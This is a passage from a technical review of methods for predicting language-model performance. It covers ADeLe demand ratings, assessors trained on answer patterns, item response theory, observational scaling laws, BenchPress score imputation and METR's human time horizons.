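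| Inputs to the assessor | Random questions | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broad groups of the same inputs | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most important inputs | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| 16 demands, without atypicality, volume or unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
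| One shared assessor: all 19 inputs and the model's identifier | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.735 |

Going from six inputs to 19 raises the AUROC by 0.027 on random questions but only by 0.005 on withheld benchmarks. The extra ratings seem to help an assessor tell familiar types of question apart more than they help with unfamiliar ones. When the researchers added inputs one at a time, starting with the most important, the results on unfamiliar data stopped improving after about eight, which they suspect was due to overfitting.

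The six inputs are knowing what one knows, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. The researchers chose them by their importance to assessors trained on the whole collection. That choice used results from the benchmarks they later withheld, so 0.742 may be slightly too high for a truly new benchmark.

The best choice of scales also varies with the model. Unguessability, abstraction and knowing what one knows were important for all three model families. Logical reasoning was the second most important input for the Llama models but not among the top ten for the distilled Qwen models. The researchers therefore recommend against discarding scales on the basis of one set of benchmarks or models.

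On random questions, the three extraneous inputs alone provide 72% of the full assessor's improvement over guessing, and on withheld benchmarks they provide 58%. Removing them from the full set, however, lowers the AUROC by only 0.011 on random questions and 0.016 on withheld benchmarks. Atypicality and volume correlate with most of the other demands, so the other ratings can largely replace them.

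Unguessability is harder to replace. On withheld benchmarks, the six inputs, which include unguessability, predicted performance better than the 16 demands without it. This isn't surprising, since the number of answer options affects every model's chance of success and has little to do with the abilities a question requires.

A single rating can also predict performance fairly well. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and an assessor given only this rating reached an AUROC of 0.729 on random questions and about 0.70 on withheld tasks and benchmarks. On withheld benchmarks, this is slightly better than the fine-tuned model. For the distilled Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this assessor also did slightly better than the preprint's results for all 19 inputs. On average, though, the full set of ratings scored about 0.05 higher, and a single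 difficulty rating cannot show which ability a model lacks.

The shared assessor learned from the results of all 15 models at once, with an identifier for each model. This gave it 15 times as many rows of training data, but the rows covered the same questions, and its predictions were no better than those of the separate assessors. The supplement suggests that a description of each model might work better than an identifier, but leaves this for later research.

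### Predicting without a trained assessor

A model's ability profile and a question's demand profile are on the same scales, so a simple formula can compare them. For each scale, the researchers subtract the demand *d* from the ability *a* and apply the logistic function σ. They then combine the *n* results with a generalised mean:

$$S=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r\right)^{1/r}$$

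The number *r* determines how much a strength can offset a weakness. At *r* = 1, the formula is the ordinary average. As *r* approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values. When *r* is extremely negative, the result is close to the lowest value.

The preprint uses a small example with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The calculation below leaves out unguessability.

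| Scale | Ability | Demand | Difference | σ(difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The ordinary average is 0.67, the geometric mean is 0.52 and the minimum is 0.12. According to the preprint, failure is predictable here because the second ability is too low. Of the three, only the minimum clearly predicts failure. At *r* = 0.25, which had the highest AUROC in the study, the formula gives 0.57.

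With 18 scales, one weakness has even less effect on the prediction. If a model's ability exceeds the demand by 3 on 17 scales and falls short by 2 on the last, the geometric mean is 0.85. Multiplying the 18 values, as the measurement layouts did with navigation and vision, would give 0.05. But multiplying would also give only 0.42 for a model that exceeded every demand by 3, because it compounds 18 small risks of failure as if they were independent.

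Using the models' estimated abilities, the formula had an average AUROC of 0.757 at *r* = 0.25, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary average and 0.738 for the geometric mean. The researchers interpret this as evidence that strengths only partly offset weaknesses. The profiles can help predict performance without further training, but the best calibration error was 0.106, about ten times that of the trained assessors. The abilities were also estimated from the models' results on the same collection, so this isn't a test on new benchmarks.

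The comparison of *r* values is weak evidence about compensation, because the full formula includes the chance of guessing correctly as a nineteenth value in the mean. This chance is 0 for an open question, and a geometric mean is 0 if any of its values is 0. Unless the researchers adjusted such cases, the geometric version gives even the most able model no chance of answering an open question correctly. This may explain why its average calibration error was the worst of the three versions, at 0.206.

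A random forest assessor predicted success on withheld benchmarks better than logistic regression did, with an AUROC of 0.747 compared with 0.710. For o1, the difference was about 0.10. One possible reason is that some weaknesses can't be offset. Logistic regression adds up the effects of the demands, so a low demand on one scale can always offset a high demand on another, whereas a random forest can learn that one very high demand is enough to cause failure. But a random forest can also capture other irregularities, such as a sudden drop in success between two levels of the same scale.

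Whether a strength can offset a weakness probably depends on the question. In the supplement's example of recognising a person, a familiar voice can make up for a blurred face. In a language model, strong reasoning may make up for a missing formula but not for a missing date. A single value of *r* for all questions can't represent this difference.

### Errors in the ratings

All these predictions depend on a language model's judgement of what a question requires. To check this judgement, five people rated 50 questions on each scale and then discussed their ratings to reach a consensus. The researchers measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.7. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people's initial ratings and 0.86 between GPT-4o's ratings and their consensus.

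This index can be high even if the raters don't distinguish well between questions. If most questions belong at the same level, raters can agree on those by always giving that level. For verbal expression, the human consensus put about two thirds of the 50 questions at one level.

GPT-4o made some clear mistakes. It gave a basic question about fertilisation a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, where the human consensus was 0, perhaps because it treated biology as applied science. The researchers report no case in which GPT-4o's rating was two or more levels too low. When they shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, which shouldn't affect the demands, agreement between the old and new ratings averaged 0.92 and was lowest for everyday knowledge, at 0.74.

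GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models tested. If it fails a question because it misunderstands it, it might also misjudge the question's demands. The researchers compared its disagreements with the human raters to its failures and found an average correlation of −0.06 over the 18 scales, which they interpret as little or no association. But the correlations for individual scales ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences. With 50 questions per scale, a correlation stronger than about 0.28 in either direction should arise by chance one time in 20, and five of the 18 were stronger than that.

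Changing the rater is a more convincing check. With ratings from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, the AUROC was 0.835 on random questions and 0.739 on withheld benchmarks, almost the same as with GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o also remained the most predictable of the 15 models, so its predictability can't be due to its having rated the questions itself.

The researchers argue that random rating errors hide part of the true relation between demands and success, which makes their results look worse than they should. Better raters should then improve the predictions, but not where the ratings cannot reflect a difference. For example, two wordings of a question usually get the same ratings even if a model answers one correctly and fails the other.

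### Overlapping scales

If two ratings always rise and fall together, an assessor can't tell which demand causes a failure. Abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two other scales and was also closely related to metacognition and logical reasoning in general. The researchers argue that two scales are redundant only if nobody could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. Such questions can exist even when the correlation is 0.8, and the researchers attribute most of the overlap to benchmarks whose creators did not try to test one ability at a time.

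This reply defends the scales as concepts, but it is a weaker defence of the ability estimates, because a question rated 4 for both abstraction and logical reasoning counts towards both curves. If a model fails many such questions, its estimated ability drops on both scales, even if only one of the two demands caused the failures. According to the supplement, correlations in the collection do affect these estimates. Adding questions with a different combination of demands can change an ability estimate, although duplicating existing questions at one level doesn't.

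Overlap harms prediction less, as long as new questions combine demands in similar ways. A new benchmark may combine them differently, which could explain part of the fall in AUROC from 0.838 for random questions to 0.747 for new benchmarks. The researchers think that more varied training questions could close this gap, but they have not tested this.

The collection has too little data to show whether some scales help predict success. Most of its questions require neither spatial reasoning nor modelling other minds. Among questions where spatial reasoning was the highest demand or tied for highest, a higher rating did not go with a lower success rate, whereas it did for the other 17 scales.

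### Reasoning models and the top of the scale

Predictions for new benchmarks were weakest for reasoning models. The AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.882 on random questions to 0.826 on withheld benchmarks, while the AUROC for o1 fell further, from 0.853 to 0.710. The fine-tuned model scored 0.704 for o1 on withheld benchmarks, so using the demand levels gave almost no advantage. The advantage was between 0.006 and 0.044 across the six reasoning models in the study and between 0.045 and 0.106 across the other nine models.

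The researchers' main explanation is that the questions were too easy. Few of them reach level 5, and the best models answered many of those correctly. When a model succeeds at every level, the ratings can't separate its successes from its failures. Reasoning models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next, and no rating of the question could predict which will happen.

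The ceiling also affects the ability estimates. Some models have estimated abilities above 5, the highest rating. To get these values, the researchers extend the curve beyond the data and assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20. They give this assumed point as much weight as all the real data together. A model with an ability of 7 is predicted to fail half of the questions at level 7, but this prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve because no question is rated that high.

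As a remedy, they propose a second rubric that would divide questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. Older ratings and abilities would remain valid. Finding enough questions may be the harder part, because the new levels would need hundreds of problems that the best models often fail but graders can still mark reliably.

This matters more for current models than for the 15 in the study, the best of which date from 2024 and early 2025. A model that answered 95% of the collection correctly would give an assessor only about 800 failures to learn from, spread over 63 tasks. Some of those failures would be on questions with a wrong answer key. The method does not depend on particular models, and a reduced collection of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same ability profiles with less computation. But the reduction removes questions with similar demands and adds no harder ones.

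Other researchers have begun to use rated demands for different purposes. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rates each problem on 16 similar scales and uses the four highest ratings to choose advice for the model while it works. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on the demand levels to measure propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. Another team could test the predictions more strictly by rating questions written after 2024 and publishing its estimates before running a current reasoning model on the questions.

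## New models described by their answers to a few questions

The ADeLe study fitted each model's assessor to marked answers from thousands of questions. Somebody would have to repeat that work for every new release, and companies have to switch models when providers such as OpenAI retire old versions. *100 instances is all you need* proposes testing a new model on about a hundred reference questions and using its pattern of right and wrong answers as its system descriptor. An assessor trained on earlier models uses this pattern to predict how the new model will do on other questions. This works for any model that somebody can run, even if its developer discloses nothing about its size or training.

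### From a hundred answers to a prediction

The method starts with a table of several earlier models' marked answers to the same questions. The researchers choose the reference questions from this table. For each earlier model and question, they combine features of the question's text with the model's results on the reference questions, written as a list of ones and zeros. They train a classifier on these combinations to predict whether the model answered the question correctly.

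When a new model appears, it answers only the reference questions. The classifier receives the model's list of ones and zeros together with the text features of the next question.

The text features were either an OpenAI embedding of the question or its similarity to each of the reference questions. Similarity worked better more often. Suppose a question about a notice period has a similarity of 0.8 to a reference question on contract law and 0.1 to one on algebra. The 0.8 is a good sign only if the new model answered the law question correctly. Logistic regression cannot learn this from the separate inputs, because it adds up their effects independently. Some versions therefore used each similarity multiplied by the model's result on that reference question. The products for law and algebra are 0 and 0.1 for a model that got only the algebra right, and 0.8 and 0 for one that got only the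 law right. XGBoost can learn such combinations without the multiplication.

They tried six ways of choosing the reference questions. Three used clustering, which groups similar questions and takes the one closest to the centre of each group. The other three used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions and takes the questions that reflect each one most strongly. They measured the similarity between questions using the questions' text, earlier models' results on them, or item response theory. Reference questions chosen at random did about as well. Using exactly 100 questions is not critical either, since performance levelled off at around 100 on the test data but peaked at around 30 on the data used for choosing settings.

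### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The researchers tested the method on two collections. They made the test models as different as possible from the earlier ones.

| | HELM-Lite | KindsOfReasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,285 from 6 datasets | 37,529 from 22 datasets |
| Earlier models | 22 from several developers | 10 from OpenAI, up to GPT-3.5 |
| New models | 8 from Anthropic and Meta | 4 versions of GPT-4 |
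| Tasks withheld in turn | mathematics; law; common sense, medicine and other subjects | arithmetic; causal reasoning; common sense and world knowledge; other kinds of reasoning |

The shared assessor was compared with three others. A *specific* assessor was trained on the new model's results on all the training questions. A second was trained on the pooled results of the earlier models and used nothing from the new one. A third was trained only on the new model's answers to the reference questions.

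On random questions, the specific assessor always had the highest AUROC, usually by a small margin. The shared assessor almost always matched or beat the other two, so the earlier models' results and the new model's hundred answers both helped with prediction.

The hundred answers from each new model replaced perhaps a few thousand, rather than the 26,270 marked answers that the specific assessor used in KindsOfReasoning. Cutting that assessor's training set to 3,000 questions generally made little difference, except when the researchers withheld arithmetic.

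Predictions were generally worse on withheld tasks, and no method was clearly best. In four of the seven tests, at least one of the two simpler assessors beat the shared one, and in some tests even the specific assessor did poorly. The researchers suspect that the shared assessor overfitted to the training tasks and that text embeddings don't capture what makes a question hard in general.

The small number of earlier models may be another reason. KindsOfReasoning has ten, of which eight were used for training and two for choosing settings. Eight models and 21,016 questions make 168,128 rows, but only eight different answer patterns, all from older OpenAI models. A classifier can use each pattern just to identify the model, much as a predictor can use the share of code in the training data to recognise a model's family. It then has little basis for interpreting GPT-4's pattern, which presumably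 contains more correct answers than any of the eight.

### How many questions a predictor lets through

*PredictaBoard* tests how useful specific assessors are, which matters if a hundred answers can nearly replace one. Its 492 pairings combine 41 models with four ways of turning a question's text into numbers and three kinds of classifier. Each assessor learned from one model's results, so none needed a system descriptor.

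Besides AUROC and the Brier score, Pacchiardi and colleagues measured how many questions a user could accept while keeping the share of errors among them below a fixed limit. They ranked the questions by predicted success and accepted as many from the top as the limit allowed. In the first section's invented example, the predictions were 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the model succeeded on the first and third requests. With a limit of 20%, the company can accept only the first request, or 25% of the total. With a limit of 40%, it can accept the first three, because one error in three is 33%.

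The most accurate model in the study answered 75% of the MMLU-Pro exam questions correctly. With a perfect assessor, a user could accept 94% of the questions while limiting errors to 20% of those accepted, or 79% with a limit of 5%. With an assessor that can't tell which questions the model will get right, the user could accept none, since the model's 25% error rate is over both limits. The best real pairings did well at the 20% limit, but the accepted share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero for limits stricter than 5%. The ranking also changed with the limit, so a company should test assessors at the error rate it can tolerate.

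This measure combines the model's accuracy with the quality of the predictions. A model that is right 82% of the time can answer every question and stay within the 20% error limit without any assessor, so the best pairings all used models from the top quarter for accuracy.

The pairing that accepted the most questions at 20% was a version of GPT-4o with logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings. When this assessor wrongly predicted success with high confidence, the questions were typically short and looked straightforward. The correct answers it had rated least likely were to very long questions, many of them about law or engineering. One was about a Detroit shop owner who took cash across the border without reporting it, and the assessor gave GPT-4o a 35% chance of answering correctly. The assessor seems to have learned that long, technical questions are hard, which is reasonable but doesn't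 help with short trick questions.

On BIG-Bench Hard, which was not in the assessors' training data, users could accept fewer questions, and different pairings performed best. Part of this change is unrelated to the assessors, because the collection has no BIG-Bench Hard results for the three GPT-4o versions, which include the most accurate model.

### Item response theory

A hundred answers show how able a model is overall and, less precisely, where its strengths are. Item response theory summarises the first of these in a single number. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is:

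$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The table shows two questions with a difficulty of 3.

| Ability of the model | Chance of success, slope 2 | Chance of success, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 38% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 88% | 62% |

The steep question separates weak models from strong ones well, so a model that fails it probably has an ability below 3. Failing the other question is much weaker evidence of low ability. Some questions have a negative slope, meaning stronger models do worse on them, perhaps because the answer key is wrong.

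The program estimates all these numbers from a table of right and wrong answers. It starts with rough estimates of the models' abilities and finds the slopes and difficulties that make the recorded answers most likely. It then holds those fixed, improves the ability estimates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. Once a new model has answered some of the questions, the program can estimate its ability and its chances of answering each of the others correctly.

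In *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to predict an instance's difficulty from its features, which extended the method to instances that no system has answered. They calculated difficulties for 18 benchmarks, using results from between 10 and 2,310 AI systems for each. They recommend fixing all the slopes at 1, because the resulting difficulties were easier to predict.

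On withheld instances from the 12 benchmarks with tables of features, the rank correlation between predicted and calculated difficulty ranged from 0.65 to 0.90. It was 0.83 to 0.96 for three of the four image benchmarks that used raw pixels, but at most 0.12 for the fourth, CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and at most 0.18 for the two collections of film reviews. On these last three benchmarks, the predictions had larger errors than always guessing the average difficulty. Of the 18 benchmarks, the reviews are the most similar to the questions people ask language models. But each collection had only 872 texts and results from 10 or 12 systems, which is very little data for learning what makes a text hard.

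Another experiment tested what can be learned about a particular system from estimates of difficulty. Researchers altered 1,000 images of handwritten digits and compared the images' estimated difficulty with one image classifier's errors.

| Alteration | Estimated difficulty | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.07 | 0.2% |
| Watermark that gives away the digit | −3.09 | 0% |
| Medium blur | −2.75 | 17.0% |
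| Strong blur | −2.45 | 76.5% |
| Changes designed to fool the classifier | −2.77 | 100% |

Blur made the images more difficult and raised the error rate. The images designed to fool the classifier had about the same estimated difficulty as those with medium blur, yet the classifier got all of them wrong. The estimate describes how hard an image is for systems in general, whereas these images exploit one system. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest using the mismatch as an alarm, since a good system that fails on many easy images may be under attack, but the mismatch can only be detected after the system has run.

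### When the population changes

In item response theory, a question's difficulty is relative to the models whose answers were used to estimate it. The simplest consequence is that the scale can shift. Programs usually set the average ability to a fixed value such as 0, so if all the models improve equally, every question appears easier. The shift causes no error if the abilities are also on the new scale, because the formula depends only on the difference between ability (*θ*) and difficulty (*b*).

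A change in what the models are good at is more serious. Suppose that three out of ten older, large models get a long multiplication right and seven know the year a small museum opened. Among ten small reasoning models, nine get the multiplication right and two know the year. The multiplication is harder than the museum question for the first group but easier for the second, so shifting the scale can't make the two orders agree. An assessor that learned difficulty from the first group would misjudge which question a small reasoning model is likely to fail. Rated demands such as ADeLe's don't have this problem.

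A single system that fails easy instances and solves hard ones can also distort a difficulty scale. Item response theory reduces this effect by giving more weight to systems whose results fit the general order of difficulty. This may be one reason why Martínez-Plumed and colleagues could predict difficulties estimated with item response theory (average correlation 0.79) better than the share of systems that failed (0.65).

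### Published scores as a substitute for training details

Whole benchmarks can also serve as reference questions. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used published benchmark scores to solve a problem with compute-based scaling laws. Model families differ in how much they gain from the same training compute, so each family needs its own law, but most families have only three to five model sizes for fitting one. Developers of commercial models may also not disclose the compute they used.

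The researchers collected the scores of 77 open base models from 21 families on widely used benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is a kind of general average, the second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

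These three numbers form a model's descriptor **S**. A logistic curve then predicts its score on a more complex task:

$$\text{score}=h\,\sigma(\boldsymbol{\beta}\cdot\mathbf{S}+\alpha)$$

All families share the weights **β**, the constant *α* and the maximum *h*. Within each family, the components of **S** rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the intercept and slope differ between families. If a model trained on carefully selected text scores as well as a Llama 2 model trained with ten times the compute, the two have similar descriptors and get similar predictions. A law based on compute alone would underestimate the first model's performance.

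Ruan and colleagues tested whether weaker models' results could predict those of stronger ones. They fitted the curves to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and predicted the scores of 30 larger models. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which earlier research had reported sudden jumps in ability. For two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removed school mathematics from the descriptor, because the prediction would otherwise have been too easy. The three-number descriptors predicted the larger models' scores much more accurately than training compute did.

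They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 models released since, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions remained accurate. This is stronger evidence than the first test because the researchers could no longer adjust the formulas to fit the results. In the first test, many of the larger models also had smaller models from the same family in the data used to fit the formulas.

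There is less evidence on agents. The researchers withheld the best 10% of models and predicted their average scores on two collections of agent tasks. The withheld models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were close, but three results are too few to establish the size of the typical error. Programming skill had a large weight in the predictions for both collections.

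None of these tests predicted the performance of a model that nobody had run. Even the formulas published in advance needed each new model's benchmark scores as inputs. They forecast how a model with certain scores would do on another task, but not when such a model would appear.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The method needs scores on the same benchmarks for every model, but developers no longer report a common set. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores up to May 2026 for 84 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 benchmarks. Scores were missing for 77% of the model-benchmark pairs.

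BenchPress estimates missing scores by giving each model and each benchmark two numbers. It first converts every score *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 95% to 97% counts for more than one from 50% to 60%. The program then adjusts the models' numbers while keeping the benchmarks' numbers fixed, does the reverse, and repeats both steps until their products match the converted known scores as closely as possible. The program needs a few scores from a new model, on any of the benchmarks, to calculate its two numbers.

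| Test | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly hidden scores | 4.6 |
| Five benchmarks chosen to predict the rest | 3.93 |
| Five cheaper benchmarks | 4.55 |
| 27 new models, five known scores each, training data from before their release | 4.83 |

The last row is the most realistic test. The results in the two rows above it are probably a little optimistic, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table of scores. The error for new models is only slightly higher than for randomly hidden scores, so the relations between benchmarks seem to have stayed fairly stable from one release to the next. However, new models often have close predecessors in the table, although the researchers kept only one setting of each model to avoid near copies.

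Some of the remaining error comes from variation in the scores themselves. A model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points between runs, and a different harness can change it by more than 5. The median error of 4.83 points is therefore not much larger than the difference between two published results for the same model, though half of the predictions were further off. BenchPress gives each prediction a range that should contain the true score 90% of the time, taking into account how many scores the model and the benchmark have and how recent the comparable models are.

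GPT-5's estimates from written descriptions of benchmarks were wrong by about 14 points on average. The comparison with BenchPress is only rough, because the models and benchmarks differ and BenchPress's error is a median, which is usually lower than an average. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that five real scores predict performance better than a good description of the task.

BenchPress and observational scaling laws both predict average scores on whole benchmarks, so the insurance company would still need an assessor to predict which of its requests will go wrong. None of the studies discussed here includes a comparable test of answer patterns on models from 2025 or 2026.

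### What the answers cost

A model's answers reflect everything that shaped it, including training steps the developer keeps secret. But if a model gets half of a hundred questions right, the margin of error for its overall success rate is about 10 percentage points either way. A hundred questions spread evenly over the 22 datasets of KindsOfReasoning would also include only four or five from each, too few to show reliably that a model is weak at one kind of reasoning. These limits may be why the choice of reference questions mattered so little.

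Assessing a new model from only a hundred answers also depends on earlier work. In HELM-Lite, the assessor was trained on 43,200 marked answers that were already public, from 18 models that each answered 2,400 questions. An insurance company that wants predictions for its own contracts would first have to write a set of questions, run several models on all of them and mark the answers. This work is worthwhile if the company expects to assess many new models, since each one then adds only a hundred answers. The company should also keep the reference questions private, because a model trained on them would look more able than it is.

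Five benchmark scores cost nothing if the developer has published them. Otherwise they can be expensive, as MMLU-Pro alone has more than 11,000 questions.

These methods require a model that somebody can run. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model has only its planned size, data and compute. If the developer has already trained smaller models in the same family, they can use observational scaling laws to combine this information with test scores. The smaller models' scores show how the components of **S** rise with compute, and the developer can extend that trend to the planned model to predict its scores on complex tasks. The first model of a new family has no earlier models to provide a trend, so the developer has to rely on compute and data until there is an early version to test.

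## Software tasks described by human working time

Item response theory derives a question's difficulty from the results of other AI systems, so the difficulty can change when the systems do. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead predicts performance from one feature of each task, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. ADeLe's volume rating is a language model's estimate of a similar quantity, but METR paid people to do most of the tasks and timed them.

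*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a trading program run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. On all but the shortest tasks, the models worked as agents that could run code. A program scored every result.

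### One horizon and one slope

For a task that takes a person the time *t*, the predicted chance of success is:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

The number *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks on which the model has a 50% chance of success. It is an ability in the same sense as in the measurement layouts, but measured in human working time. The slope *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both numbers to each model's own results.

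Kwa and colleagues found that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. The table is for a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. It assumes a ratio of five, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

| Human time | Doublings above or below the horizon | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | −2.3 | 80% |
| 15 minutes | −2 | 77% |
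| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | +2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | +4 | 8% |

The 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the prediction is σ(0.6 × 2), or 77%. The 4-hour task is two doublings longer, so the prediction is σ(−1.2), or 23%. If the slope were 1 instead of 0.6, the predictions would be 88% and 12%.

One can estimate the horizon of a model that doesn't exist yet by extending the trend in earlier models' horizons, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The planned release date then serves as a rough description of the system.

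### How much human time explains

Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. The researchers averaged each task's success rate over all the models. The logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in these averages (the paper gives both 0.80 and 0.83 for R²).

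Predicting a single run is harder than predicting an average over many models, because averaging removes most of the effects of luck and of each model's peculiarities. The wide range of tasks also raises the R², much as the mix of easy and hard benchmarks raised ADeLe's AUROC. The first version of GPT-4 solved 98% of the tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, but only 23% of those in the main collection, which take between a minute and 30 hours.

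Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks and replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. A possible reason is that, in recordings Kwa and colleagues watched, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

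To test the curve, Nguyen and Fithian sorted the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks and withheld a fifth of the families at a time. The curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, mainly because of models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models the curve and the line made nearly the same predictions. The straight line had one slope for all models. It had predicted better than METR's original version, which gives each model its own slope, on 11 of the 12 measures, so separate slopes seem to add little.

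The same data indicate that the predictor lacks some input features. When a model attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If its chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, this would be expected in about 60% of cases. Other features of the tasks must therefore determine many of the outcomes, as the language of the text did for the translation system that always failed on Basque.

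### Messiness

One candidate predictor is what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They checked the longer tasks for 16 factors that often make real work harder than a test, including a novel situation, a limited resource that the task uses up, an environment that changes by itself, and the potential for an early mistake to do permanent damage. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

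The researchers compared each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Success was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point of messiness. Messiness explained 25% of the variation that length did not explain. If the 15-minute task in the example scored three points above average, its predicted chance of success would fall from 77% to about 53%.

This adjustment may work less well on new tasks, because the researchers estimated it from the same tasks they used to measure its effect. They also chose factors they expected to cause trouble for current models. They warn that these choices probably exaggerate the effect and that the adjustment may work less well for much older or newer models. Messiness made less difference to the rate of progress. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both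 the messier and the tidier half.

### Whose working time

The human time also depends on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues gave three models real problems from METR's own code repository and compared how long the code's maintainers and outside contractors took on them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Adding simple comments to ten files, for example, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts at it.

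For a model with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, the predicted chance of success is 90% using the maintainer's time and 41% using the contractor's. The models' results on the repository problems were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This is weak evidence because there were only a handful of problems, but it makes sense, since the models, like the contractors, had not worked on the code before.

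Estimated times can distort the horizons too. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, includes estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems estimated at under 15 minutes. Based on the estimates, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. The stronger model o1 had a slightly longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified (51 minutes) than on METR's tasks (39 minutes). The estimates are too low mainly for the easy problems, which determine the horizons of weak models.

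### Office work

Outside software, the relation between human time and success can be much weaker. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of task involving text, taken from a US government list of what people do in each occupation. People with experience of the job rated the outputs from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

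A tenfold increase in human time lowered the acceptance rate by 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to about 53%. With the slope of 0.6 from the software example, the same increase would lower it from 60% to 17%. In about half of the job families, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of human time from zero. Average acceptance ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, so job type may be a more useful input than human time.

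Workers reported how long each task takes, and errors in their reports may partly explain the weak relation, since such errors would flatten the curve. The researchers also used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model seemed likely to save time, which may have removed some long tasks that models can't do. The curve stayed flat when the analysis accounted for differences between the 41 models, so those differences do not explain it.

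### Few measured times for the longest tasks

Measuring the limits of strong models requires long tasks, but timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive. METR (2026) reported in January that its enlarged collection had 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, of which only 5 had measured human times and the rest had estimates. Even the measured times may be too short, because they come only from successful attempts. On the longer tasks, people often failed more than half the time, and some who gave up might have succeeded after many more hours.

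A few long tasks can also strongly affect the fitted curve. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. Its estimated horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

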